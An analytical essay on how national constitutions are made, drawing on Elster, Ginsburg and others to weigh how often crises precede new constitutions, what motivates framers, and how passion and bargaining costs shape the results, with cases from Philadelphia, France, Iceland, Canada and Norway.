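# Constitution-making in crises and what it suggests for decisions in a fast AI transition

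## How a constitution gets written, and what moves the people who write it

A constitution sets out who may govern a country, what they may do with that power, and how anyone can change these rules. The people who write one usually mean it to last for generations, yet they often write it in a few months, during a revolution, after a lost war or while a regime is falling apart. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, took a random sample of the constitutions written since 1789. In the 148 cases where they could date the start and finish of the work, the median time was ten months.

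### What counts as a constitution

Britain relies on conventions and scattered statutes, but nearly every other country has a document that its people recognise as the constitution. The social theorist Jon Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, lists three features that distinguish such a document from ordinary law: the country calls it the constitution, it deals with more fundamental matters, and it is harder to amend. The three do not always occur together. New Zealand's parliament can amend the country's constitution like any other law. Israel has no document called a constitution, because its politicians could not agree after 1948 on whether they wanted one. But since 1950 its parliament, the Knesset, has passed basic laws on the government, the army and the courts that serve much the same purpose.

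The Comparative Constitutions Project's *The Constitutional Chronology*, which lists more than 3,500 constitutional events since 1789, uses a broader definition. It counts any document that is called a constitution, has the status of highest law, or sets up or suspends an executive or a legislature. A military ruler's decree can meet that last condition, so statistics on constitutions cover the charters of dictators as well as those of democracies. Military governments were behind 92 of the 291 cases for which Ginsburg and colleagues knew the type of regime.

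Most constitutions have three parts in common. One establishes the parliament, the executive and the courts, and divides powers among them. Another lists rights, which protect individuals and minorities even against a majority. A third sets how hard it is to change the rest, often by requiring more than a simple majority. Electoral law is frequently left out of the document, but Elster treats it as part of the subject because so much of political life depends on it.

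### From the convener to the voters

Whoever convenes a constitutional assembly often does not choose its members. In 1787 the Continental Congress, the weak central body of the newly independent American states, called the Federal Convention in Philadelphia, but the state legislatures chose the delegates, except in South Carolina, where the legislature left the choice to the governor. Louis XVI summoned the French Estates-General in 1789, and the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, meaning everyone else, elected their own deputies. The king had decided that the Third Estate would have as many seats as the other two combined. In occupied West Germany the Western Allies ordered the writing of what became the 1949 constitution, and the state parliaments chose the delegates. Conveners often give the assembly instructions, which Elster calls upstream constraints. The need to have someone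 approve the finished text creates downstream constraints.

Today voters usually elect the delegates, choosing mainly by party or programme. According to *Constituent Assemblies*, by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, voters for some early assemblies chose by character instead. Selection can also be indirect. Provincial legislatures nominated the members of India's assembly in 1946. Only some Indians could vote for those legislatures, so critics asked how an elite body could create a democracy, but the assembly did adopt universal suffrage.

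The drafting process depends a good deal on the size of the body doing it. Philadelphia had 55 delegates, not all present at once, and they could argue with one another. The French assembly of 1789 had about 1,200 members and held most of its debates in full session. Gouverneur Morris, who had been one of the most active delegates in Philadelphia, watched it and complained that the members spent half their time bawling. Large modern assemblies hand most of the writing to committees, and party leaders settle many of the hard questions in private, so outsiders often cannot trace how a clause got into the text. Sometimes a small commission writes the first draft. In Afghanistan, a commission with foreign advisers wrote the 2004 constitution in relative secrecy and sent it to the president's office before a large assembly, the Loya Jirga, debated and adopted it. Ginsburg and colleagues suspect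 that the earliest participants have the most influence in such a sequence, because everyone later works from an existing text. However, early drafters may limit their proposals to what later participants will accept.

Drafters may consult the public while they write. Brazilians sent some 64,000 proposals to the assembly of 1987–88, though it is unclear how many a delegate could read.

Many countries require a two-thirds vote or something similar to amend their constitution, but assemblies nearly always adopt a new one by simple majority. Elster and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a country without a working constitution would still have none if the vote failed. They admit that this explanation fits less well where an old constitution is still in force, and suggest that the answer there depends on how badly it works. A bare majority is risky, though. Spain's fiercely anticlerical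 constitution of 1931 passed with 53 percent, and the editors cite it as a text that damaged the country's social cohesion. The West Germans aimed for 80 percent in 1949 and got it.

The last stage is ratification, in which people who didn't write theَdraft approve the finished version. Many processes skip it. The American framers sent their draft to specially elected conventions in the states. Elsewhere the usual method is a referendum, which has become more common since the early twentieth century. Voters sometimes reject the draft, as the French did with the first version of their 1946 constitution. Their approval can also have no effect. In Iceland, parliament ignored a favourable vote because the referendum was only advisory.

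An attempt can fail at any of these points. Oancea (2026), in *A Year in Constitution-Building*, counted one new constitution in 2025, which Guinea adopted under a military regime. That year, Ecuador's voters voted against convening an assembly, Haiti's transitional government abandoned its plans for a new text, and a finished draft failed in The Gambia's National Assembly.

### Assembly, parliament or executive

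A constituent assembly is elected or appointed to write a constitution and then disbands. A constituent legislature is an ordinary parliament that also writes the constitution. In a hybrid of the two, voters elect an assembly only to write the constitution, but it stays on afterwards as the legislature. In an executive-centred process, a president, monarch or junta controls the text and adopts it alone or with a referendum.

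Ginsburg and colleagues found out who formally took part in 460 of the 806 national constitutions that came into force between 1789 and 2005.

| Who took part | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent legislature alone | 89 | 19% |
| Constituent legislature and executive | 78 | 17% |
| Executive and referendum | 57 | 12% |
| Constituent assembly alone | 53 | 12% |
| Constituent assembly and executive | 42 | 9% |
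| Executive alone | 40 | 9% |
| Constituent legislature, executive and referendum | 16 | 4% |
| Hybrid assembly alone | 15 | 3% |
| Constituent assembly and referendum | 13 | 3% |
| All other combinations and cases | 57 | 12% |

Only a minority of constitutions come from the kind of founding most people picture, in which a special convention meets, writes and disbands. When Ginsburg and colleagues sorted the processes by their central actor, they counted 178 constituent legislatures, 103 constituent assemblies, 84 executives and 26 hybrids. Executives had some part in about half of all processes, but that figure is rough, since it includes presidents who did nothing except sign. A referendum doesn't mean that the public had much say either, since military regimes used the combination of executive and referendum more than any other method.

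Special conventions are very rare after armed conflict. Zulueta-Fülscher and Bisarya (2018), in *(S)electing Constitution-Making Bodies in Fragile and Conflict-Affected Settings*, examined 37 constitutions from such settings between 1991 and 2018. Only Colombia's, in 1991, came from an assembly that voters had directly elected solely to write it. Executives led 12 of the processes, and unelected, partly elected or indirectly elected bodies led another 10. Legislatures wrote 13. Seven of these had an explicit mandate from voters to do so, and six took on the job after their election. The parties to the war in Bosnia and foreign powers negotiated that country's constitution. Referendums followed in 25 of the 37 cases, most often where voters had had the least say in choosing the drafters. The two data sets use somewhat different categories, so their percentages are not directly comparable,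 but the difference is large.

### The gap that Elster set out to fill

When Elster wrote his 1995 essay, historians had described many single episodes of constitution-making, and political scientists had studied ordinary lawmaking and the effects of presidential and parliamentary systems. He could not find a book or article that explained in general terms how constitutions are made. He sketches an explanation that combines the constraints on the framers, their goals, their beliefs about what an institution will do, and the voting, bargaining and persuasion by which an assembly turns many preferences into one text. The essay ends with two paradoxes about crisis and constitution-making, both of which depend on its account of motives.

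Nearly all of Elster's examples come from Europe and North America, chiefly from Philadelphia, revolutionary Paris and Eastern Europe after 1989. He said he knew too little about other regions to interpret their experience. This seriously limits his account, because 35 of the 37 post-conflict constitutions just mentioned come from elsewhere. Later scholars have filled much of this gap with case studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia. Progress has been slower on the general question of how the conditions of drafting affect the result. In 2009 Ginsburg and colleagues still thought that nobody could answer it with authority.

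### Reason, interest and passion

Elster sorts framers' motives into three kinds. Reason is an impartial concern for the public good or individual rights. Interest is the pursuit of advantage for oneself, one's group or one's institution. Passion is emotion, whether a sudden impulse or a lasting feeling such as hostility between ethnic groups.

Elster's best example of reason comes from Czechoslovakia. Just after communism fell, Václav Havel, the dissident who became president, and his advisers in the Civic Forum movement wrote the electoral law for the assembly that was to draft a new constitution. Havel liked majority voting in principle because it lets people vote for individuals rather than party lists. It would also have given Civic Forum a sweeping victory, as it had given Solidarity in Poland in June 1989, but Havel's group saw that as a drawback. They chose proportional representation,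 which gives each party seats in line with its share of the vote, because they wanted every political tendency in the assembly, including the Communists they had just defeated. One of Havel's collaborators told Elster that people would see the decision as either the glory or the weakness of the revolution.

It turned out to do serious harm, because the Communist deputies, notably those from Slovakia, became what Elster calls constitution wreckers in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*. In that later essay he widens his idea of reason to include well-informed beliefs about means as well as impartial aims. Even a framer with impartial aims can do harm by misjudging what an institution will do, though a clever partisan can do more.

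Elster thinks personal interest is a rarer motive than cynics suppose, and the most blatant case he knew came from the same country two years later. Czechoslovakia was a federation, with a Federal Assembly above the parliaments of its Czech and Slovak halves. To dissolve it legally, federal deputies had to vote to abolish their own assembly. The Czech parliament, which had only one chamber, put a second into the new Czech constitution of 1992, and many observers saw this Senate as an offer of seats to Czech federal deputies who voted for dissolution. After the federation ended, the Czech parliament broke its side of the bargain to deny rivals public attention, and three years later there had still been no Senate election and none was scheduled. The evidence for the motive is partly hearsay, but without the bargain the second chamber is hard to explain, since single-chamber assemblies in Hungary,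 Slovakia and Bulgaria all wrote single-chamber constitutions.

Group interest matters far more. Large parties ask for majority voting and small ones for proportional representation. A party with a popular presidential candidate wants a strong presidency. In federations, small states want equal representation, while large states want representation by population. Slovakia, with a third of Czechoslovakia's people, secured half the seats on the constitutional court.

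Institutional interest is at work when a body writes a large role for itself into the constitution. Elster points to the parliaments that drafted the Polish constitution of 1921 and the French one of 1946, both of which did their best to weaken the executive, and he concluded that ordinary legislatures should not write constitutions. Here the numbers are against him, at least in part. Ginsburg and colleagues scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on 21 formal powers of parliament. Texts from constituent legislatures averaged 0.37 and texts from constituent assemblies 0.38, which is no difference at all. Texts from executive-centred processes averaged 0.30, and that gap is statistically significant. The measure covers only powers on paper, and members of a special assembly may expect to sit in the next parliament, in which case they have much the same interest as legislators. Even so, it looks as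 though the more serious worry is a president or a general with a pen. (Some caution applies there too, since a country that lets its ruler write the constitution probably had a weak parliament to begin with.)

Elster's example of a standing passion comes from Bulgaria, where the ethnic majority controlled the process in 1990–91 and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in the region, at the expense of the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority. A sudden passion helped end feudalism in France on 4 August 1789, when deputies gave up feudal privileges partly out of fear that peasants would burn their castles.

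It is hard to tell which motive is at work, because nearly everyone claims to be moved by reason. For example, a large party defends majority voting as a source of stable government, and a small party defends proportional representation as fair. Elster denies that all such talk is insincere. He argues that if nobody cared about the public interest, nobody would gain by appealing to it. This is a good argument, but it only requires that some listeners care, or that speakers think some do. The framers themselves might all be hypocrites.

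Elster's reading of one case moved in this direction. In May 1791 the French assembly voted unanimously, on a motion by Robespierre, to bar its members from the first ordinary legislature. In 1995 Elster presented the vote as a reasoned decision by the deputies to shield themselves from institutional interest. In the later essay he adds that many of them were probably afraid of not looking disinterested enough. The sacrifice went badly, because it filled the new legislature with inexperienced men whom the radical Jacobin clubs easily dominated.

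## How often new constitutions come out of a crisis

In his 1995 essay, Elster wrote that countries almost always make a new constitution in the wake of a crisis or some other exceptional circumstance. Burning castles, lost wars and collapsing regimes recur in his cases, and he does not think this is chance. He gave no count, but he surveyed when constitutions appeared and what set them off, and he listed very few exceptions.

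### Seven waves and eight triggers

Constitutions come in waves. Elster's survey starts with the years from 1780 to 1791, when several American states, the United States, Poland and France wrote theirs. In 1848 revolutions broke out in more than fifty countries, counting the small German and Italian states separately. Many of these countries adopted constitutions, but victorious counterrevolutionaries often soon replaced them with their own. After the First World War, Poland, Czechoslovakia and defeated Germany adopted constitutions. After the Second, Germany, Italy and Japan wrote new ones under Allied supervision. The break-up of the British and French empires produced a much longer wave, which began in India and Pakistan in the 1940s and sped up in the 1960s. Portugal, Greece and Spain replaced their dictatorships' constitutions between 1974 and 1978, and formerly Communist countries in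 Europe adopted a couple of dozen more after 1989.

Behind these waves Elster finds eight kinds of triggering circumstance.

| What set off the process | Elster's cases |
|---|---|
| Social and economic crisis | United States 1787, France 1789–91 |
| Revolution | France 1830, France and Germany 1848 |
| Collapse of a regime | Southern Europe in the 1970s, Eastern Europe around 1990 |
| Fear that a regime will collapse | Poland 1791, France 1958 |
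| Defeat in war | Germany after both world wars, Italy and Japan after the Second |
| Reconstruction after war | France 1946 |
| Creation of a new state | Poland and Czechoslovakia after the First World War |
| Liberation from colonial rule | United States after 1776, many countries after 1945 |

This list is broad, and some of Elster's "exceptional circumstances" may have been fairly calm. A colony that negotiates its independence needs a constitution because it has none of its own, whether or not there is a crisis. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that most states born since 1789 wrote a constitution within their first year, while states that already existed in 1789 waited another 85 years on average. So the birth of a state is reason enough to write a constitution.

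The American entry raises a different difficulty, because the United States was prosperous in 1787, whereas France in 1789 had a bankrupt treasury, a disastrous harvest and a cruel winter. Many Americans nevertheless believed that partisan state legislatures were ruining the country by printing paper money and cancelling debts. Elster argues that the existence of this belief matters more than its accuracy in explaining what people did. That is fair as an explanation of the Philadelphia convention, but counting a perceived crisis as a crisis makes the general claim hard to test, because people seldom set out to replace a constitution unless they believe something is badly wrong.

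### Why constitutions come in waves

Elster dismisses two of the clusters as coincidence: the American, French and Polish constitutions of 1787–91, and the fall of the southern European dictatorships around 1975. For most of the others he gives one of two explanations.

Sometimes a single event, such as the end of a world war or of an empire, put many countries in the same position at once. In other cases there was a chain reaction, by which Elster means that the upheaval behind one country's constitution, rather than the constitution itself, set off similar upheavals elsewhere, which then led to constitutions. The Paris revolution of 1848 gave Germans an example to follow, and he thinks that the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union did the same for the Czechs and Slovaks in 1992 by making an abstract possibility vivid. Events abroad can also change people's estimate of the danger.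 When the Soviet Union did not intervene in Poland in 1989, Hungarians concluded that it would probably leave them alone too, and its inaction in East Germany then reassured the Czechoslovaks. Poland's Round Table Talks between the regime and the opposition also became the model for later transitions.

There is some statistical evidence that constitution-making spreads across borders. Elkins and colleagues modelled the risk that a country would replace its constitution in a given year, using 12,454 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 185 countries. Each new constitution among a country's immediate neighbours in the previous five years was associated with a 12 percent higher risk, even after allowing for coups, wars and changes of regime. A higher number of new constitutions worldwide was associated with a very slightly lower risk. This suggests that countries follow their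 neighbours more than a global trend, though neighbours may also share troubles, such as a regional slump, that the model captures badly.

### Sweden, Canada and Iceland

In 1993 the Canadian political scientist Peter Russell made the stronger claim that no liberal democracy had achieved comprehensive constitutional change except in a cataclysmic situation, such as revolution, world war, the withdrawal of an empire, civil war or the threat of imminent break-up.

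Elster returned to the question in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, where a table sorts some two dozen Western attempts by whether there was a crisis and whether the attempt succeeded. Nearly all of them, beginning with Philadelphia and Paris, had a crisis and succeeded. France alone accounts for several, since each of its five republics began amid war, revolution or the threat of a military coup. The German attempt of 1848–49 is an odd fit among the successes because its constitution never took effect. Sweden succeeded without a crisis, while Canada failed twice without one, in 1990 and 1992. Iceland had a crisis and failed, although Elster put a question mark after it.

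Sweden's undramatic reform took almost two decades and involved two parliamentary commissions. In 1969 Sweden decided to abolish the upper house of parliament, against the wishes of many of that house's members across party lines, and in 1974 it replaced a constitution that had been in force since 1809. If this counts as comprehensive change, Russell's claim is false. At least one scholar has called the reform "institutional" rather than "constitutional" change because Sweden carried it out so routinely, and excluding it on those grounds would save the claim. But excluding reforms because they were calm makes the claim true by definition and therefore uninformative.

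At least two Western European countries besides Sweden have adopted wholly new constitutions outside a crisis, though Elster knew of no case other than Sweden's. Switzerland and Finland both did so in 1999, with no war, revolution or collapse in sight. They are still counterexamples even if a defender of Elster could say that the stakes were low, since both constitutions did a good deal of tidying up. The Swiss updated their existing text, and the Finns merged several constitutional acts into one.

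The stakes were high in Canada, where Quebec had never accepted the constitution of 1982. Elster considers that constitution a partial exception to the rule, because it came about in somewhat tense circumstances. Federal and provincial leaders twice negotiated a package of changes to win Quebec over. The Meech Lake Accord lapsed in June 1990, when two of the ten provinces had not ratified it by the deadline. The broader Charlottetown Accord lost a national referendum in October 1992. Russell concluded that his generation of Canadians would not try again to agree on a broad package to prevent a crisis of national unity, and that only an actual crisis would bring them back to the subject. In 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by little more than one percentage point, but even then no new constitution followed.

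Whether Canada belongs among the calm cases is debatable. Its leaders were trying to prevent a break-up, and Russell himself lists the threat of break-up as a cataclysm. Elster counts the fear of regime collapse as a trigger in France in 1958. The danger in France was more immediate, since paratroopers had already landed in Corsica that May, while in Canada a province might one day vote to leave. But anyone who uses that difference as evidence has to draw the line between crisis and calm before looking at which attempts succeeded. If Canada is counted as a crisis case, it becomes an example of an attempt that failed during a crisis.

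Iceland's attempt to write a new constitution began with the crash of its banks in October 2008, when protesters made a new constitution one of their demands. A Constitutional Council drafted one in four months in 2011. The council received 323 proposals from the public and approved its draft unanimously, according to nordics.info's *Iceland’s Constitutional Revision and the “New Constitution”*. The draft largely kept the parliamentary democracy of the 1944 constitution and added social and environmental rights. Experts criticised it, but voters backed it in the advisory referendum of 2012.

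Parliament then let the draft lapse. In March 2013 it postponed further discussion and changed the rules for adopting amendments during the next term. The change was supposed to make reform easier, but Gylfason (2013), who had sat on the council, objected in *Putsch* that under these rules the 1918 referendum on Iceland's separation from Denmark would have failed. The government lost its majority in the election that spring, and the next government had no interest in the draft. Three modest amendments proposed by a party committee in 2016 also failed to get a majority. A broad coalition then planned a revision in two steps between 2018 and 2025, and Prime Minister Jakobsdóttir spoke of a "holistic reform". *Will Iceland Get a New Constitution?*, an essay on the new process, forecast that little would come of it, which has been correct so far.

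Icelanders were still arguing about the draft in 2026. *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið* (Guðmundsdóttir 2026) describes it as the work of well-known people and activists at a time when everyone was in shock from the crash. The draft would have added a clause letting Iceland transfer state powers to international bodies. The constitution in force still has no such clause, but parliament has repeatedly approved these transfers by simple majority, relying on a 1992 legal opinion (Valsson 2026, *Bókun 35*). Some reform is proceeding through ordinary law. *Election Reform Would Create 27 Adjustment Seats* (Iceland Review 2026) reports that a Justice Ministry working group has proposed cutting fixed constituency seats to 36 and using the other 27 to bring the parties' seat totals closer to their shares of the vote.

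Elster thinks public outrage was strong enough to start the process but faded as the economy recovered, and the timing fits. But his paper also offers a rival explanation: the draft would have ended the heavy over-representation of rural districts in parliament, and parliament rejected it. Members who owe their seats to the old system have reason to block a new one however angry the public is. Rejecting the draft also did not leave Iceland without a constitution, because the 1944 one stayed in force. I would not put much weight on Iceland as evidence that a crisis must stay acute until the final vote.

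### About half, on a worldwide count

Using data from the Comparative Constitutions Project, which covers every independent state, Ginsburg and colleagues report that about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a military conflict, an economic or domestic crisis, a change of regime, a change of territory or a coup. That share is much lower than "almost always" implies. They conclude that crises often precede constitutions, but that scholars have probably underestimated how many countries write one without a crisis.

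Much of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Elster studied a couple of dozen well-known Western assemblies. Latin America alone accounts for almost a third of all constitutions, and rulers there have often replaced the text for their own purposes. Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas did so in 1937, when the constitution would have stopped him from standing again. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, under rule that Elkins and colleagues describe as consistently authoritarian. According to Ginsburg and colleagues, new constitutions in socialist states, such as those of the Soviet Union in 1936 and 1977 and China in 1982, seem to follow the arrival of new leaders, who could appeal to the Marxist idea that society develops in stages. The link is loose in at least the 1977 case, because Leonid Brezhnev had by then led the Soviet Union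 for thirteen years. None of these episodes resembles Philadelphia or Weimar. Established democracies may well come closer to Elster's rule. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, an article on Latin America, suggests that they fit the theory that new constitutions are adopted during revolutions and major political crises.

The two claims also rest on different methods. Elster looks for what lay behind each constitution, with no time limit, while the Project applies a fixed three-year window. General Pinochet's constitution for Chile took effect in 1980, seven years after the coup that brought him to power, so it falls outside the window even though it was clearly connected with the coup. The window can also link a constitution to a mild recession that happened to come before it but had nothing to do with it.

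The figure is rough. In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues put about half of all replacements within three years of a regime transition, which they define as a move of at least three points on a standard scale of democracy. If both figures were exact and measured the same thing, counting wars, slumps and coups as well would add almost nothing to the total, which is hard to believe. The samples or definitions probably differ.

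### Half compared with what?

If exactly half of all constitutions come within three years of a crisis, whether that is a lot depends on how much of history falls within three years of a crisis. The Project's list of crises is long, and each opens a window of several years, so these windows could cover a large share of history.

Let *s* be the share of all country-years that fall inside such windows, and *h* the share of new constitutions that do. The rate of constitution-making inside the windows, divided by the rate outside them, is then

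(*h* / *s*) ÷ ((1 − *h*) / (1 − *s*)).

When *h* is one half, this reduces to (1 − *s*) / *s*.

Elkins and colleagues count 571 constitutional replacements in 12,454 country-years, or about 46 per thousand. If, for illustration, 300 of every thousand country-years fall in crisis windows, half of the 46 constitutions, 23, come in those 300 years, a rate of 7.7 percent a year. The other 23 come in the remaining 700 years, a rate of 3.3 percent. New constitutions are then about 2.3 times as frequent near a crisis. If the windows covered only 100 years in a thousand, the ratio would be nine. At 500, the two rates would be equal, and above that, new constitutions would be less frequent near a crisis than at other times.

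Elkins and colleagues do not report what share of country-years fall within crisis windows, but their model allows a rough estimate. In the year of a coup and the two years after it, the risk that a country will replace its constitution is 2.2 to 3.4 times as high, depending on what else the model includes. Defeat in war multiplies the risk by about 1.5 in the full model. If crises of every kind were as disruptive as coups, crisis windows would have to cover between 23 and 31 percent of country-years for half of new constitutions to fall within them. Most crises are probably milder than a coup, in which case the windows would cover more country-years and the ratio would be lower. This is guesswork, but it suggests that a crisis roughly doubles the chance of a new constitution rather than increasing it tenfold.

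Among changes of regime, roughly half of the transitions towards democracy and about a third of those towards authoritarian rule have a new constitution within three years. At the average rate, a country has about a 13 percent chance of replacing its constitution in any three years. A democratic transition therefore raises the chance almost fourfold, and an authoritarian one raises it to about two and a half times the average. If "within three years" also covers the years before the transition, the comparison figure rises to about 28 percent and the effect is much smaller. Most constitutions survive even major shocks such as wars and coups.

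All these figures cover only constitutions that countries adopted. They leave out failed attempts, so we can't use them to test Elster's further claim that calm conditions make agreement harder to reach. His own table has three attempts without a crisis, of which Sweden's succeeded and Canada's two failed. Adding Switzerland and Finland makes three successes in five attempts. Five cases are far too few to settle the question, so the claim has to rest mainly on the argument behind it.

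## Elster's two paradoxes and the argument behind them

Elster ended his 1995 essay with two paradoxes. Countries usually write constitutions in conditions that make it hard to write good ones, and without a crisis they usually don't write one at all.

The first paradox depends on Elster's view that framers must argue impartially and look beyond their own time, because a constitution also governs people who are not yet born. Members of an ordinary parliament can trade votes so that each group gets some of what it wants most, but the unborn have nobody to trade for them. A crisis makes impartial, long-term argument difficult because it stirs up passion and strengthens anyone who can threaten the assembly with troops or a crowd. So on Elster's account, framers get their task only when a good solution is unlikely, contrary to Marx's view that mankind sets itself only the tasks it can solve.

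The same problem limits Elster's own remedies. He suggests that a constitution should take effect some time after its adoption, which would weaken short-term and partisan motives. But he concedes that a country in crisis can seldom wait that long.

For the second paradox, Elster cites Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where reform stalled because nobody urgently needed new institutions. Poland is a weaker example now than in 1995, because it adopted a new constitution in 1997 without another emergency. One could still see that constitution as a late part of the transition that began in 1989.

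### Why bargainers need a cost of delay

Elster bases the second paradox on an axiom from the economist John Cross: if people don't care when they agree, they don't care whether they agree at all.

Suppose that two parties both want a new constitution but each wants its own electoral system. A party gets 60 if its own version wins and 40 if the other's does. Each month it can give in and take 40, or hold out in the hope that the other side gives in first. If it sees a 10 percent chance of that happening in the coming month, holding out is worth

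0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 40 = 42,

minus the cost of a month's delay. When delay costs nothing, 42 beats 40 and both parties hold out. A month later the sums are the same, so they hold out again. Even if each becomes certain that the other will never yield, waiting is still worth 40 and neither has a reason to move. But if each month costs a party 5, holding out is worth only 37, and it does better to give in at once.

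The example works even if nobody is angry or afraid. The parties only need to lose something by delaying, and a crisis is one way to bring that about. A deadline can be another, if missing it hurts them. Canada's Meech Lake Accord had a deadline, but when the deadline passed, the country carried on under its existing constitution. Delay must also hurt everyone who can block a deal. If one party loses 5 a month and the other loses nothing, the first has reason to give in and the second gets its way.

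### Six propositions about passion

In his later paper on political psychology, Elster gives emotion the part that the cost of delay had played in the 1995 essay. He defends six propositions:

1. Most constitutions come out of a crisis.
2. Passions usually run high in a crisis.
3. People under the influence of a strong passion are prone to irrational beliefs.
4. Only strong passion can give a country the will to see a new constitution through.
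5. It follows that the process of making a constitution is usually flawed.
6. It follows that the finished constitution is often flawed as well.

He considers the first five strong tendencies with few exceptions, and the last a weaker one.

The link between constitutions and crises is looser than Elster supposed, since only about half of new constitutions worldwide follow a crisis within three years. In nearly all the crisis cases he studied, the crisis did stir passions, though not in every framer. In Norway in 1814, members of the Union party stayed calm while the Independence party was in a state of exaltation, and the Independence party prevailed. But the cases he studied are dramatic ones, while the worldwide figures also count recessions as crises, and a recession may not stir the drafters' passions.

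It is also hard to tell whether framers were acting from passion. Someone who takes an umbrella because he "fears" rain has made a forecast and feels no emotion. Elster says we can recognize gut-level fear by reactions out of proportion to the threat and by irrational beliefs. This may be a sensible way to judge a single person, but it makes the third proposition hard to test. If historians use irrational beliefs to identify passion, they can't use the same cases to show that passion causes irrational beliefs.

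Elster describes three ways in which passion distorts belief. People believe what they hope is true, or sometimes what they fear is true. Urgency, a preference for acting now over acting later, keeps them from gathering information. Because of the hot–cold empathy gap, they fail to foresee that the emotion will soon fade. Elster admits that outside the laboratory nobody can distinguish a distorted belief about a risk from a greater willingness to run it. This is a large concession, because he does not regard a taste for risk as irrational. The Norwegians who defied Sweden in 1814 may have misjudged the odds, or they may have thought independence worth pursuing even with a small chance of success.

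The fourth proposition has a good argument behind it. A reform often hurts a few powerful people, who organise against it, while the much larger number it helps don't organise to support it. Before 1789 many people recognised that France's old provinces were an inefficient muddle, but one privileged group or another blocked every attempt to redraw them. The revolutionary assembly then divided the country into départements. During the debate the deputy Clermont-Tonnerre argued that anarchy was a frightening but necessary passage, because nobody can impose uniform measures in calm times.

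Passion is perhaps the most common way to overcome entrenched interests, but it is not the only way. Sweden overcame the resistance of its upper house without much passion. Reformers can also win support by compensating those who stand to lose, as Czech politicians tried to do with their new Senate.

This matters for the fifth proposition, which Elster says needs no evidence because it follows logically from the earlier ones. Tendencies weaken when combined. Suppose half of constitutions come out of a crisis, passions run high in 80 percent of those cases, and they distort the framers' beliefs in 80 percent of those. Passion stirred up by a crisis then distorts the making of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 percent of constitutions. If no country could adopt a constitution without strong passion, the figure would be 80 percent. So the claim that constitution-making is generally flawed, rather than often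 flawed, depends heavily on the word "only".

### Whether the passion lasts into the drafting

Passion can distort a constitution only if the framers feel it while they work. The median constitution-making process takes ten months, and emotions usually fade quickly, though Elster says that little if anything is known about the rate. Anger may therefore lead people to demand a constitution but fade before the framers write it. The people who demand a constitution are also often different from those who write it. In Iceland, protesters demanded one, and a council wrote the draft more than two years later.

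Fresh events can renew the passion, as they did in France in 1848. The drafting committee began work on 19 May, four days after a crowd had invaded the assembly, and delivered its first report on 19 June. Later that week the workers of Paris raised barricades over the closing of the National Workshops, which had given jobs to the unemployed. By 27 June the government had violently put down the uprising. The committee delivered its final report on 30 August. Elster thinks the first report reflected a fear of offering the workers too little, and the final one a fear of offering them too much. Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee, recalled that outside events and the enthusiasm of the moment had deprived it of its freedom of mind.

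Passions can also arise within an assembly. On the night of 4 August 1789, after a bishop proposed abolishing exclusive hunting rights, a duke told his neighbours that he would take the bishop's tithe in return, and then proposed abolishing the tithe. Elster distinguishes emotions that framers bring with them from those that arise among them, or between them and their audience. Distance from the streets helps reduce both kinds but can't eliminate either. Ecuador's framers had such distance in 2007–08, when they worked in a small village behind police roadblocks that visitors needed a permit to pass.

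In principle, a country could let public anger start the process and shield the framers from it while they write. But somebody must still adopt the draft over opposition from largely the same interests that blocked reform before, and by then the anger may be gone. The ideal process would need public pressure at the start and the end and calm in between, which is hard to arrange.

### From a flawed process to a flawed constitution

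Elster holds the sixth proposition only weakly because framers who are deluded about one thing can still write sensibly about another. The French leaders who introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 wrongly expected the new voters to support them out of gratitude. Their mistake was about an election and did not have to affect the text of the constitution.

The delusion probably helped Norway. In January 1814 the Treaty of Kiel transferred the country from the Danish crown to the Swedish one. Sober observers knew that independence was hopeless, but on 17 May an enthusiastic assembly elected a Danish prince as king and adopted what Elster calls the most liberal constitution in Europe. Norway soon had to accept the Swedish crown, though it kept nearly every clause that didn't directly concern sovereignty. According to Elster, contemporaries and historians agree that a constitution negotiated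 on a realistic view of the situation would have served Norway much worse. The ugliest clause of the 1814 constitution excluded Jews from the country, and calmer framers might well have written it too. Elster attributes it to "cold" prejudice, since there were no Jews in Norway at the time and the framers were repeating European clichés.

Other constitutions did suffer from being written in a crisis. The assembly at Weimar wrote Germany's 1919 constitution in six months, amid violence at home and pressure from abroad, while also acting as a legislature. One article let the president take emergency measures, which parliament could revoke. Another let him dissolve parliament. Together, they let a president threaten dissolution whenever parliament considered revoking a measure, and Elster believes this opened Hitler's way to power. In France in 1848, many framers feared that a popularly elected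 president would be Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte and that he would stage a coup. They chose popular election anyway and, on the last day of debate, added a clause that automatically removed from office any president who dissolved the assembly. Bonaparte won the election and staged his coup three years later.

The French clause is good evidence of wishful thinking, because the framers had seen the danger and trusted a sentence to prevent it. The German case is less clear. Elster says only that a calm assembly *might* have noticed how the two articles worked together, and calm people often miss such things.

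The argument also depends on the meaning of "flaw", which Elster applies both to constitutions that are unstable and to those that fail the test of impartiality. He thinks the American constitution fails the test of impartiality because the framers' exaggerated fear of the people led them to put too many checks on popular majorities. He calls this a minority view, "particularly fragile" because he isn't a professional historian. Judged by stability, the American constitution is the most successful on record, despite a civil war.

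### Peter drunk and Peter sober

An old justification for constitutions compares them to chains that people put on in their sane moments so that they will not destroy themselves in a frenzy. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, begins by asking why a nation that bases its laws on consent would tie itself to an old agreement that it has deliberately made hard to change. The self-binding answer is that the nation is like Peter when sober restraining Peter when drunk. A second chamber and a demanding amendment procedure give tempers time to cool, and a bill of rights protects minorities from a majority's worst impulses.

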